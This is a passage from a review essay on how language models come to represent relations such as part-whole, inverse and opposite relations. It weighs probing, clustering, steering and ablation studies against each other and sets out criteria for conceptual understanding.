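Opiełka and colleagues selected attention heads for how well they grouped the prompts by relation, then reported how well the selected heads did this on the same prompts. With thousands of heads to choose from, some could score well by luck.

Chance is a real concern in the 2025 study, which has nine sets of prompts covering three relations in three formats. If a head reacted to accidental features of the prompts and sorted the nine sets into three groups of three at random, it would have a 1 in 280 chance of matching the three relations perfectly. The larger Llama model has enough heads for this to happen several times. The 2026 study has 21 sets covering seven relations, which can be grouped in about 36 billion ways, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

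Shared cues are harder to rule out. Prompts about tense contain verbs in every format, and prompts about plurals contain nouns, so a head that detected word classes could tell the two kinds of prompt apart without representing either relation. Gawin's probe had the same problem. Opposites and synonyms are a better test because both can start from the same adjectives. A stricter test would select heads using some of the relations and test them on the others, using new words. The steering prompts were at least different from those used to produce the vectors.

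Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, ranked heads by the two methods in 17 models, though for a different task. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers switched off the heads in ranked order and compared the drop in performance with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads.

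| Heads switched off | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest effect on the answer (function vectors) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best grouping by pattern (concept vectors) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |

Both kinds of head therefore matter to performance. This modifies the conclusion of the earlier paper, in which Opiełka and colleagues found no sign that concept-vector heads drive the answers. They had restored one head at a time in a corrupted prompt, which can miss heads that support the answer jointly. However, the random heads did not come from the same layers as the selected ones, so some of the extra damage may be due to the heads' position in the network.

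*Causality ≠ Invariance* does not specify whether its models were base models or instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning might have contributed to the clusters. But it doesn't seem necessary for either kind of head. Pinier and colleagues tested seven base models and ten instruction-tuned ones, and in all 17, removing the concept-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads. Todd and colleagues used only base models.

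### Are examples a form of supervision?

The objection that LREs bring in supervision also applies to prompts, because the model groups prompts by relation only after seeing example pairs that someone chose for their shared relation.

But the weights again stay fixed, and two to five pairs are too few to teach a model what an opposite is. The model has to recognise the relation from what it already knows, then apply it to a word not among the examples. The prompting results best fit the idea that pretraining supplies the structure and something else, here a prompt, makes it explicit.

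Finding concept-vector heads also requires labels, though, because a researcher has to know which prompts share a relation to pick the few heads that reflect it. This is a mild form of training a probe, in which the researcher selects heads instead of learning weights. Finding such heads doesn't show that the model's full running vector groups prompts by relation, which would be closer to Gawin's standard.

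The relations in the two studies by Opiełka and colleagues also overlap only partly with Gawin's. Categories correspond to the kind-of class, and causes belong to the functional class, but neither study included part-whole pairs. To fill this gap, one could place a pair such as (wheel, car) after a few other part-whole pairs and repeat Gawin's analysis on the whole vector at every layer.

### Prompts that create a new arrangement

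A prompt can also produce structure that pretraining never supplied, which further complicates the question. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved at random from word to neighbouring word and gave the resulting list to the base version of the smaller Llama 3.1 model. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of its last word.

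After several hundred words, the average vectors for the words began to form a grid. Park and colleagues measured this by adding up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring words i and j

Here h is a word's average vector over the most recent part of the list. E fell as the list grew longer and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. In the early layers, the word vectors were still arranged partly by the words' ordinary meanings, but in later layers the arrangement mainly followed the grid.

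Familiar relations were more resistant to change. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two directions in which the vectors varied most still showed the normal order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. Even so, the model followed the new order well once it had seen enough of it. Here too, the model's behaviour depended on structure that accounts for a minor share of the variation in its vectors.

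*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model only needs to copy earlier words to choose the next one, whereas *ICLR* suggests that it first works out the grid and then uses it. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the list, "sand" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. Switching off the attention heads that do this copying made performance much worse. The grid shape could arise because other heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it. Mixing neighbours' vectors once, starting from random vectors, produced a similar grid.

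Later work also casts doubt on how well models can use such a grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the effect in four open models. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "go to the word two rows down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40%. Some of the models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so their main difficulty was using the arrangement, not learning the rule.

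Clusters that appear after a prompt are therefore not enough to show that pretraining supplied the relation. For opposites and categories, however, the mixing of neighbouring words is an unlikely explanation for the clusters. Mixing would make words from the same prompt more alike, but it wouldn't explain why an English prompt about "hot" and a French one about "grand" produce similar vectors. In the open questions, the answer is also missing from the prompt, so the model can't copy it and must already have learned that the opposite of "clean" is "dirty".

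## What kind of text training it takes

BERT and GPT-2 learned from billions of words that were not written to teach relations, so it is hard to tell which parts they learned relations from. Ordinary prose might be enough, or a model might need text that makes a relation's rules plain, for instance by stating both that Adam is Ben's father and that Ben is Adam's son. Several groups have tested this by controlling the training text.

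### Text that states a relation both ways

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of thousands of invented groups of three people. Each description has seven sentences. Two state a relation and its inverse, such as husband and wife, and two state a symmetric relation in both directions, such as "A is the friend of B" and "B is the friend of A". The other three give each person's job. A program chose one of four wordings for each sentence and shuffled the sentences, usually producing ten versions per group. Zhu and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on this text by ordinary next-word prediction.

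To test for a general rule, they used names that were not in the training text. Each prompt gave one fact and began its inverse, as in "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the son of". They later took the original GPT-2, which had already learned from web text, trained it further on the synthetic descriptions, and repeated the test. The table shows accuracy on inverse relations.

| Groups in the training text | Trained from scratch | GPT-2 with further training |
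|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6% |
| 2,000 | about 0% | – |
| 5,000 | 18% | – |
| 10,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 20,000 | near 100% | 35% |
| 30,000 | – | 38% |
| 50,000 | – | 99% |

Symmetric relations followed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the jump reflects a change of strategy, which makes sense given the loss. If the text describes few groups, a model can predict the second half of a pair by memorizing who goes with whom. Memorizing gets harder as the number of groups grows, while a rule works for all of them. The number of groups mattered more than repetition, since the score with 2,000 groups was zero even with 100 versions of each description. With 10,000 groups, using ten versions of each description instead of one also raised accuracy on inverse relations from 13.5% to 95%.

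Learning a two-step rule took more text. Zhu and colleagues added descriptions from which a model could learn that a father's father is a grandfather. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 groups and 47.6% with 100,000.

Zhu and colleagues call such examples "logic-bearing supervision", but the models in this test learned only by predicting the next word, without relation labels. The result therefore counts against the claim that models need labels. It also counts against the claim that any text is enough, because the models failed after training on thousands of correct statements and succeeded only when the text showed the rule often enough and in enough ways.

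GPT-2's initial 6% is weaker evidence that web text is inadequate. Some prompts used odd phrases such as "acts in the role of friend to", and Zhu and colleagues sampled answers from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, so GPT-2 could have continued sensibly without giving the expected name. It is still surprising that its earlier training gave it no visible advantage at 10,000 groups, though the amount of further training may explain that.

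A model could also pass the inverse and symmetric parts of this test by copying names. In every one of those prompts, the answer is the other person just mentioned, so the model wouldn't need to distinguish "father" from "friend" to answer them all correctly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of the prompts. A stricter test would include relations that can't be reversed, because "Adam admires Ben" doesn't tell us whom Ben admires. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that simply swapping the two names may test whether a model reverses too much.

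### Why models fail to reverse facts

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and others described the "reversal curse". A model trained on a fact in one direction often can't retrieve it in the other, even when the reverse follows logically. One might conclude that the model has not learned the relation, but the trouble could also come from the order of the words. Zhu and colleagues separated the two. Suppose that the text says only "Adam is the father of Ben":

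| Question | Answer | Needs the inverse relation? | Names in the same order as the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Adam? | Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Who is the father of Ben? | Adam | No | No |

The models did far better on the first kind of question, although it seems to require more understanding. But a model could answer it by association, ignoring the word "son", because Ben is the only person whose name follows Adam's within a sentence.

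Symmetric relations give clearer evidence because a relation like "friend" has no separate inverse to learn. Accuracy still fell just as much when the question reversed the order of the names. The gap almost disappeared for jobs, where the text used both orders. There was no gap in a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting from left to right.

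In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts, the model answered 1% of reversed questions correctly, but it answered all of them correctly when the prompt contained the original fact. The model could therefore handle the inverse relation but couldn't retrieve the fact from its weights in that direction.

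Training on both directions doesn't necessarily produce one shared representation of the fact, though. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a large BERT model to predict hidden words in statements about fictional celebrities. Some facts appeared in both directions and others in only one. BERT correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about facts it had seen in only one direction. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name that came first in a fact, so BERT needed training on predicting that name.

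The vectors for a fact and its reverse were still far apart, however. A linear probe also had trouble distinguishing the step between them from the step to another fact about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stored the two directions separately. They measured the distances on only 20 facts, and their tests could miss a nonlinear connection. Even so, correct answers in both directions are not enough to show that the model uses a single underlying schema.

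Training on sentences that add no facts can help a model answer questions that reverse the facts it has learned. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to text that stated each fact in one direction. A pretrained model with a billion parameters answered up to half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none without the added sentences.

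Their explanation concerns a one-layer model that stores associations in a table. Reduced to one married couple, the table has four entries:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | p | q |
| Output: Bob | 1 | s |

The 1 stores the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and a positive q would let the model get from Bob back to Alice. Among the tables that fit the text, training in this setting favours one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of the table's complexity. For a two-by-two table,

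norm = √(sum of squared entries + 2|determinant|)

If the text fixes only the 1, the norm is smallest when p, q and s are all 0, and the model can't reverse the fact. The extra sentences also set p and s to 1. The norm is then 2.24 if q is 0 but only 2 if q is 1, so training favours the table that contains the reverse fact.

Ma and colleagues assume that the model has already learned that husband and wife are inverses. They give the two relations exactly opposite vectors, on the grounds that pretraining tends to produce this arrangement, so their theory doesn't explain how a model learns the inverse relation. The extra sentences help the model use that relation, which fits the view that later training can make existing structure more accessible.

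### A global map from local links

Models can also learn connections that don't appear directly in their training text. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They used a path-star, a network of arbitrary symbols in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model learns which symbols are neighbours, and for three-quarters of the paths it also learns to name the first symbol after the centre when given the last one. They tested whether it could do the same for the remaining paths.

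A model that stores only which symbols are neighbours would not be expected to succeed at this task. It would have to trace the path from its last symbol back to its first, one lookup at a time, within a single prediction. Training rewards only the final answer, so the model gets no signal when it has the first few steps right, and the number of possible sequences of operations grows exponentially with the length of the path. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the symbols' vectors, which left the model with little but such a lookup table, it failed.

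With trainable vectors, the models scored up to 100% on unseen paths, in networks of as many as 50,000 symbols. The vectors for the two ends of a path had moved closer together, so the model could find the first symbol in one step by looking for a nearby vector. This arrangement also formed when the models trained only on pairs of neighbours, and further training on the path task then produced high accuracy on unseen paths.

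Eigenvectors help to explain where the distant connections come from, as they do in the co-occurrence theories. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The entries of Aᵏ then count the routes of k steps between two symbols. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then

Aᵏv = λᵏv

A pattern with an eigenvalue of 2 is twice as strong in A as one with an eigenvalue of 1, but 64 times as strong in A⁶. The strongest patterns among neighbours therefore also describe connections several steps away, so a model that emphasizes them represents the rough structure of the whole network.

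Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't yet explain why larger models emphasize these patterns. A lookup table fits inside the same models and needs about as much information as the map. In small networks, the table forms after two training steps, while the map takes about 100.

The experiment is strong evidence that local text can produce structure without labels, but that structure only maps which symbols are close. The experiment uses only one kind of link, so it can't show whether pairs cluster by relation. The large networks also needed training text that stated each link in both directions. All the evidence comes from symbols, whereas natural language names things and describes their connections much less regularly.

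Such a map would also need more capacity if it covered several relations. Ravfogel and colleagues studied chains of relations, such as "the mother of the wife of". With 16 relations, there are 16³, or 4,096, possible chains of three for each subject. They prove that a model answering in one pass must either store many of these results in its vectors or have a large network to look them up. Writing out the intermediate answers removes most of the need for this extra capacity.

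### Clusters that form early and fade

Long passages of text almost never repeat, so the training data usually contains only one next word for each. Two passages with related meanings may have no next word in common, and so lack the overlap that many co-occurrence theories rely on. Neural collapse theory predicts that training will eventually make all passages with different next words equally dissimilar, whatever they mean.

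*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with artificial languages. In the simplest, each input contains a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The model has to predict a single symbol for the colour and shape, such as RED_CIRCLE. There are eight symbols, and nothing in the training data indicates that RED_CIRCLE has anything in common with RED_SQUARE.

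After about 30 passes through the data, the inputs were nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. For some models, the score for similarity to this pattern was close to its maximum of 1. By 10,000 passes the grouping had weakened, and the distance between red circles and red squares was approaching the distance between red circles and blue stars. Larger models formed clearer clusters early on and then lost more of them, so a lack of room in the vectors didn't cause the clusters.

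Shared words in the inputs probably explain the early clusters. Inputs containing "dark red" lead to four symbols, one for each shape, and so do inputs containing "light red". Early training therefore pushes the two shades in similar directions, before the model has learned to separate every combination. Zhao and colleagues proved that the first step of training has this bias in a simplified model, under assumptions about its starting point.

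The clusters also formed and then faded in a language with subjects and verbs. In a third language, where the relevant word depended on a sentence's tree structure, the clusters peaked later and remained faintly visible. Models with small vectors kept more of the clusters. Earlier layers could generally retain structure that was fading near the output.

These models saw the same few hundred or few thousand examples over and over, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once, so language models may never reach the late stage. Training on natural text also seems to follow a less simple course. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) tracks Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The share of variation between categories peaked early and then fell to about 6%. In four of the six model sizes, it later grew again, by a factor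 of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, it rose from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at step 143,000.

We therefore can't tell from a low similarity score at one checkpoint whether clusters never formed, or formed and faded. Gawin's score of 0.04 comes from the finished BERT, and an earlier stage of its training might have scored higher. A higher earlier score would undermine the claim that text prediction can't produce clusters, though it wouldn't support the claim that the finished model has them. One could settle this by running the same analysis on checkpoints throughout the training of a model such as Pythia. The checkpoints would need checking first, because in an earlier analysis for *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, eight supposed checkpoints of one Pythia model turned out to be copies of the final model.

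Mappings from subject to object may develop differently, since the OLMo models usually had good LREs for common relations early in pretraining. A model could lose its clusters and still be able to use the relation.

How long a model is fine-tuned may matter too. Longer fine-tuning might merge the two clusters that Gawin found among the functional pairs, since neural collapse removes differences within a class, but nobody has tested this.

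### Where pretraining ends and supervision begins

The rote-learning experiments by Wu and colleagues are hard to classify as either pretraining or supervision. They used next-word prediction to make the pretrained Qwen model memorize 100 invented pairs for each of five relations, such as a book and its author or a person and their mother. Each relation had its own meaningless token, placed between the two names, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on half of the pairs, using a single meaningful wording per relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

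They measured clustering as

average cosine within a relation − average cosine between relations

| Stage | Clustering |
|---|---|
| Before memorization | 0.058 |
| After 2 passes | 0.116 |
| After 20 passes | 0.191 |
| After brief fine-tuning | 0.258 |

About two-thirds of the increase came from memorization. The fine-tuning connected what the model had memorized to ordinary language. Accuracy on new wordings of the questions rose from 36% to 76%, including questions about pairs left out of the fine-tuning. For authors, eight passes over a single pair in a single wording were enough to reach about 76%.

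The clusters are weaker evidence of relational structure than their scores suggest. Wu and colleagues took each vector at the meaningless token, which was the same for every pair in a relation, so the vectors may be similar partly because they represent the same token. The relations also involve different kinds of things, such as authors and book titles or capitals and places, so a model could separate them by topic.

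But when the model memorized the pairs without the token, fine-tuning hardly helped it generalize to new wordings. The token therefore acted much like a relation label, even though it was part of the text and the model learned it by predicting words. The second stage was supervised, but its targets were the names of mothers and authors, and the model never had to name a relation.

Language modelling and task-specific supervision can have the same loss. If a language model's training text contains "wheel", "car" and then the label "part-whole", the model learns to raise the probability of that label, as a classifier does. Whether we call this supervision depends mostly on who wrote the text and why. What the model learns is likely to depend more on how often its predictions require the relation and how consistently the text marks it. Ordinary prose may mark the relation rarely and in many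 different ways, while Gawin's fine-tuning data marked it for every pair.

One could adapt Gawin's experiment to test this directly by writing the 2,500 training pairs as ordinary sentences, such as "A wheel is part of a car", and continuing BERT's original training on them, in which it predicts hidden words. If the held-back pairs then clustered by relation almost as well as after fine-tuning, the effect would not require labels. Varying the wording and number of sentences would show how much regularity the text needs.

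## What the evidence says about conceptual understanding

Gawin draws a conclusion about understanding from a measurement of distances. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. To understand a relation, a model must represent it abstractly, apart from the particular things it connects.
2. If a model represents a relation abstractly, pairs that share the relation lie close together in its embedding space.
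3. In pretrained BERT, such pairs do not lie close together.
4. So pretrained BERT does not understand relations.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

Many philosophers would accept something like the first premise. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and that this grasp helps people deal with new situations. But they argue that a single model can use memorized text for one task and a general mechanism for another. If they are right, there may be no single answer to whether BERT understands relations. It could, for example, represent kind-of relations abstractly but rely on shortcuts for functional ones.

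The second premise is the weakest. A model can apply a consistent operation to pairs that lie far apart, and a relation it uses can account for little of the variation in its vectors. Lampinen and colleagues add the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The decrypted answer is correct, but the intermediate numbers have no easily readable pattern. Neural networks probably don't work like this, because such calculations are very slow and practical limits may push networks towards simpler formats. The example shows that abstract computation doesn't require clusters, but not how often the two occur together.

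Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers nearly missed a simple representation because they probed for the wrong categories. Othello-GPT is a small model trained to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules. Linear probes trained to identify each square as black, white or empty made many errors, while small nonlinear networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. Other researchers then relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes worked. Gawin's three classes could also be the wrong categories for BERT, since each combines several ConceptNet relations.

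The third premise is true of the vectors Gawin measured, but they come from one small model that saw each pair without any context.

The reverse inference, from clusters to understanding, isn't safe either, because fine-tuning would produce clusters for almost any labels that a model can learn.

### Other criteria for understanding

If clustering is a poor criterion, alternatives include generalisation to new cases and invariance. Cao and colleagues tested generalisation by giving their probe words it had not been trained on. Opiełka and colleagues required their concept vectors to be invariant, meaning that a model represents a relation in the same way whatever the format of the question.

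A third standard is causal use. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. Beckmann and Queloz use a similar standard.

The most demanding criterion is grounding, a connection between words and the world outside language. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their replies. The octopus might pass for one of them in small talk. But if the other were attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

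One reply comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its connections to other concepts and its role in thought. On this theory, a model could learn much of what "wheel" means from text that connects wheels with cars, axles and rolling. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a second reply, from Mollo and Millière, that an internal state can represent something, correctly or incorrectly, if it has the function of doing so. On this view, training can give a state that function by keeping states that improve predictions.

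Whichever side is right, grounding doesn't support Gawin's distinction between emergent and inducible structure. Fine-tuning on ConceptNet gives BERT more words and labels but no contact with wheels or cars. If pretrained BERT lacks understanding for Bender and Koller's reason, fine-tuned BERT lacks it too.

The criteria give different verdicts on the evidence so far:

| Criterion | Pretrained models | Gawin's fine-tuned BERT |
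|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Almost none in BERT | Strong |
| Generalisation to new words | Weak, but better than the controls | Unclear, because training and test pairs may share words |
| Invariance across formats | Present in some attention heads, for relations such as opposites | Not tested |
| Causal use | Good evidence for some relations, such as capitals | Not tested |
| Grounding in the world | Absent if trained only on text | Absent |

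Fine-tuned BERT clearly does better only on clustering, which is the criterion its training directly favours.

### Adding, copying and removing

The simplest causal test is to add a direction to a model's internal vectors and see how its output changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers found a direction that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they fixed its strength at ten times the normal maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge.

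This shows that the direction can control the model's output, but a change that strong may overwhelm other mechanisms. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers could then mistake one of several causes of a behaviour for the only one.

Copying part of a vector from one run to another is gentler. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They looked for a subspace (a limited set of directions) that the middle and late layers share, and used it to split the running vector h in two:

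h = Ph + (h − Ph)

Here Ph is the part inside the subspace. They then corrupted the examples or the new description, and replaced only Ph with its value from an intact run. The measure of success was

share recovered = (log p after copying − log p corrupted) / (log p intact − log p corrupted)

where p is the probability of the right word. If log p is −1 on the intact prompt, −5 on the corrupted one and −1.4 after copying, the share recovered is 90%.

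Copying at the best layer recovered 91% of the loss from corrupted example descriptions, 88% from corrupted example words and 98% from a corrupted new description. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. Keeping only Ph preserved most of the model's performance until the final layers. Removing Ph lowered log p by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, cutting the probability to less than about 37% of its previous value. But the model could still often produce the word, so it must have had other ways to reach the answer.

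Xu and colleagues also took the step from one concept to another under one set of examples, rotated it, and applied it under a different set. This shifted the model's preference between the two words almost as much as a step taken from the same set. The model therefore uses an arrangement of concepts that persists across prompts. Xu and colleagues report similar results for opposites and capitals. However, the method finds the directions along which the answers to a single task differ, so the results are better evidence of how the model distinguishes "moon" from "sun" than of how it represents a relation that many pairs share.

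### Why removing one direction is not enough

Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that removing the direction a probe has found, and seeing whether the model gets worse, doesn't establish whether the model needed the information. Researchers often conclude that it did if the model gets worse and that it didn't if nothing changes.

Suppose a model stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. If the model's later layers use the first copy, performance collapses even though h still contains y. If they use the second copy, performance doesn't change, even though the model needs y.

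Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks, such as tracking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones so far. After removing the direction found by one probe, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, but the new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

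A better test removes the probe's direction, trains another probe, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or a limit is reached. On the other two tasks, the results were:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, as a share of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| The first probe's direction | 0% to 5% |
| Up to 100 directions from repeated probing | 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases |
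| The same number of random directions | 0% to 4% |

Two small pretrained language models, fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, lost 71% and 89% after repeated removal, compared with at most about 2% for random directions. The first row alone would have wrongly suggested that the networks hardly used the information.

Repeated removal can also leave information behind. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached the point where a linear probe failed, and even then information could survive in a nonlinear form. In one run of a small network, the model still solved the task after no linear probe could find the information. None of these tasks involved relations between words, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a study deleted one "part-whole" direction from BERT and saw no effect, that result would not show that BERT ignores the relation.

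### Human-like concepts from prediction alone

In an earlier study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether text prediction leads models to organize concepts as people do. They used only base models, which have had no fine-tuning after pretraining. They gave the main model, LLaMA3-70B, example descriptions paired with the matching words, then had it name an object from a new description. It was right 80% of the time with one example and 89% with 24.

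They also tried to mislead the model. When the only example paired the new description with an arbitrary symbol, the model repeated the symbol. As they added correct examples of *other* concepts, it switched to the proper word, which a fixed table of descriptions and words wouldn't do.

They then compared the vectors the model formed for these descriptions with human judgments and with an older set of static word vectors, FastText:

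| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of similarity | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Predicting which of three objects people pick as the odd one out | 52% | 43% |
| Sorting objects into human categories | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the odd-one-out test, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. The model did worst when people chose by colour or texture.

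This is strong evidence that learning to predict text, without task-specific labels, can produce vectors whose ordinary distances reflect meaning. It contradicts any general claim that pretraining leaves concepts disorganized. But the vectors represent single objects, and objects of the same kind tend to resemble one another. The study therefore doesn't show whether (wheel, car) and (finger, hand) would be close, since both pairs share a part-whole relation but a wheel doesn't resemble a finger.

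The results for colour and texture fit the view that some knowledge depends on the senses. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) found other gaps between models and people. They had people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, then used the ratings to predict how listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. Both sets of ratings predicted this, and larger models were closer to people. The biggest differences were in emotion, social life and whether things are alive. The study used only one storyteller, and it used the models' stated ratings instead of their internal vectors. Still, both studies suggest that text supplies much of human conceptual structure and that what is missing varies with the subject.

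### Analogy problems with unfamiliar alphabets

Gawin predicted that models trained only on co-occurrence would probably fail at analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter patterns such as *abcd* becoming *abce*. Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in training. GPT-3 did worse when Damian Hodel and Jevin West used a reordered alphabet and larger steps between letters in *Response* (2023).

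Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a broader test on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and more than 250 people in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On simple letter problems, people stayed accurate when the alphabet was reordered or replaced with unfamiliar symbols, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The models also did much worse on number grids when the missing entry was moved from the bottom right corner, though replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. On analogies between stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models but not the people.

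Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a reordered alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to find the letters' positions.

Counting is a plausible source of error. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in text. The paper concludes more generally that a failure may come from how a test is set up rather than from a missing ability.

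But Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning rather than the ability to count. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that models could usually name the next letter in a reordered alphabet, and trouble with counting doesn't obviously explain the failures on the number grids. The reply by Webb and colleagues makes a general inability to reason by analogy less likely, but it doesn't explain all the failures.

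The newest model in this exchange dates from early 2024, so the failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. They are also weak evidence about the relations in Gawin's study. Lewis and Mitchell left out analogies between single words, the kind closest to "wheel is to car as finger is to hand", because language models solve them easily, probably thanks to their word embeddings.

### Does it matter where the structure came from?

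Even if fine-tuned BERT did have an abstract representation of part-whole relations, one could argue that it counts for less than one learned from text, because fine-tuning directly targeted it. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model keeps a distinction during pretraining if it helps to predict what comes next. A distinction that helps with many kinds of text has proved useful in many situations. By contrast, Gawin's fine-tuning rewarded BERT only for sorting pairs into three groups, which it may have learned to do without understanding what the groups mean.

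The other answer is that only the result of training matters, not which kind of training produced it. A child who learned what an island is from a teacher still understands it, and Gawin uses this comparison to present fine-tuning as a normal way to acquire a concept. Mollo and Millière's account also supports this answer, since training on labels, like language modelling, selects internal states for what they do.

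The second answer is more convincing, but it requires that supervised structure can be used in the same ways as structure learned without supervision. A child who has learned about islands can work out that reaching one usually takes a boat or a bridge. Gawin tested fine-tuned BERT only on more pairs from the same three classes, so we don't know whether its clusters are useful for anything else. RelBERT is better evidence that supervised structure can transfer, because its gains extended to subjects absent from its labelled examples.

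### What researchers can conclude

An interpretability researcher who studies a relation in a model can usually justify a narrower claim than "the model understands it" or "the model doesn't":

| Result | Justified claim | Unjustified claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds on new words | The vectors contain information that goes with the relation | The model uses this information |
| A probe fails | This probe could not find the relation with these labels and examples | The information is absent |
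| Pairs cluster by relation | Distances reflect the relation or something that goes with it, such as topic | The model has a general schema |
| Pairs do not cluster | The relation has little effect on these distances | The model does not represent the relation |
| Adding or copying a direction changes the answer | The direction can affect the answer | The model normally relies on it alone |
| Removing a direction harms the model more than random removals do | The model is sensitive to losing that direction | The model needed the information |
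| Removing a direction has no effect | The model can manage without that direction | The model does not use the information |

Combining the tests would justify stronger claims. For part-whole relations, a researcher could first check that a probe works on subjects absent from its training. If it did, they could remove directions until new probes failed, and separately remove the same number of random directions for comparison. If only the first removal stopped the model from completing "a finger is part of a", and the model could still complete "a dog is a kind of", that would be good evidence that it uses a general representation of part-whole relations. Running the same tests before and after fine-tuning would show how much of that representation came from the labels.
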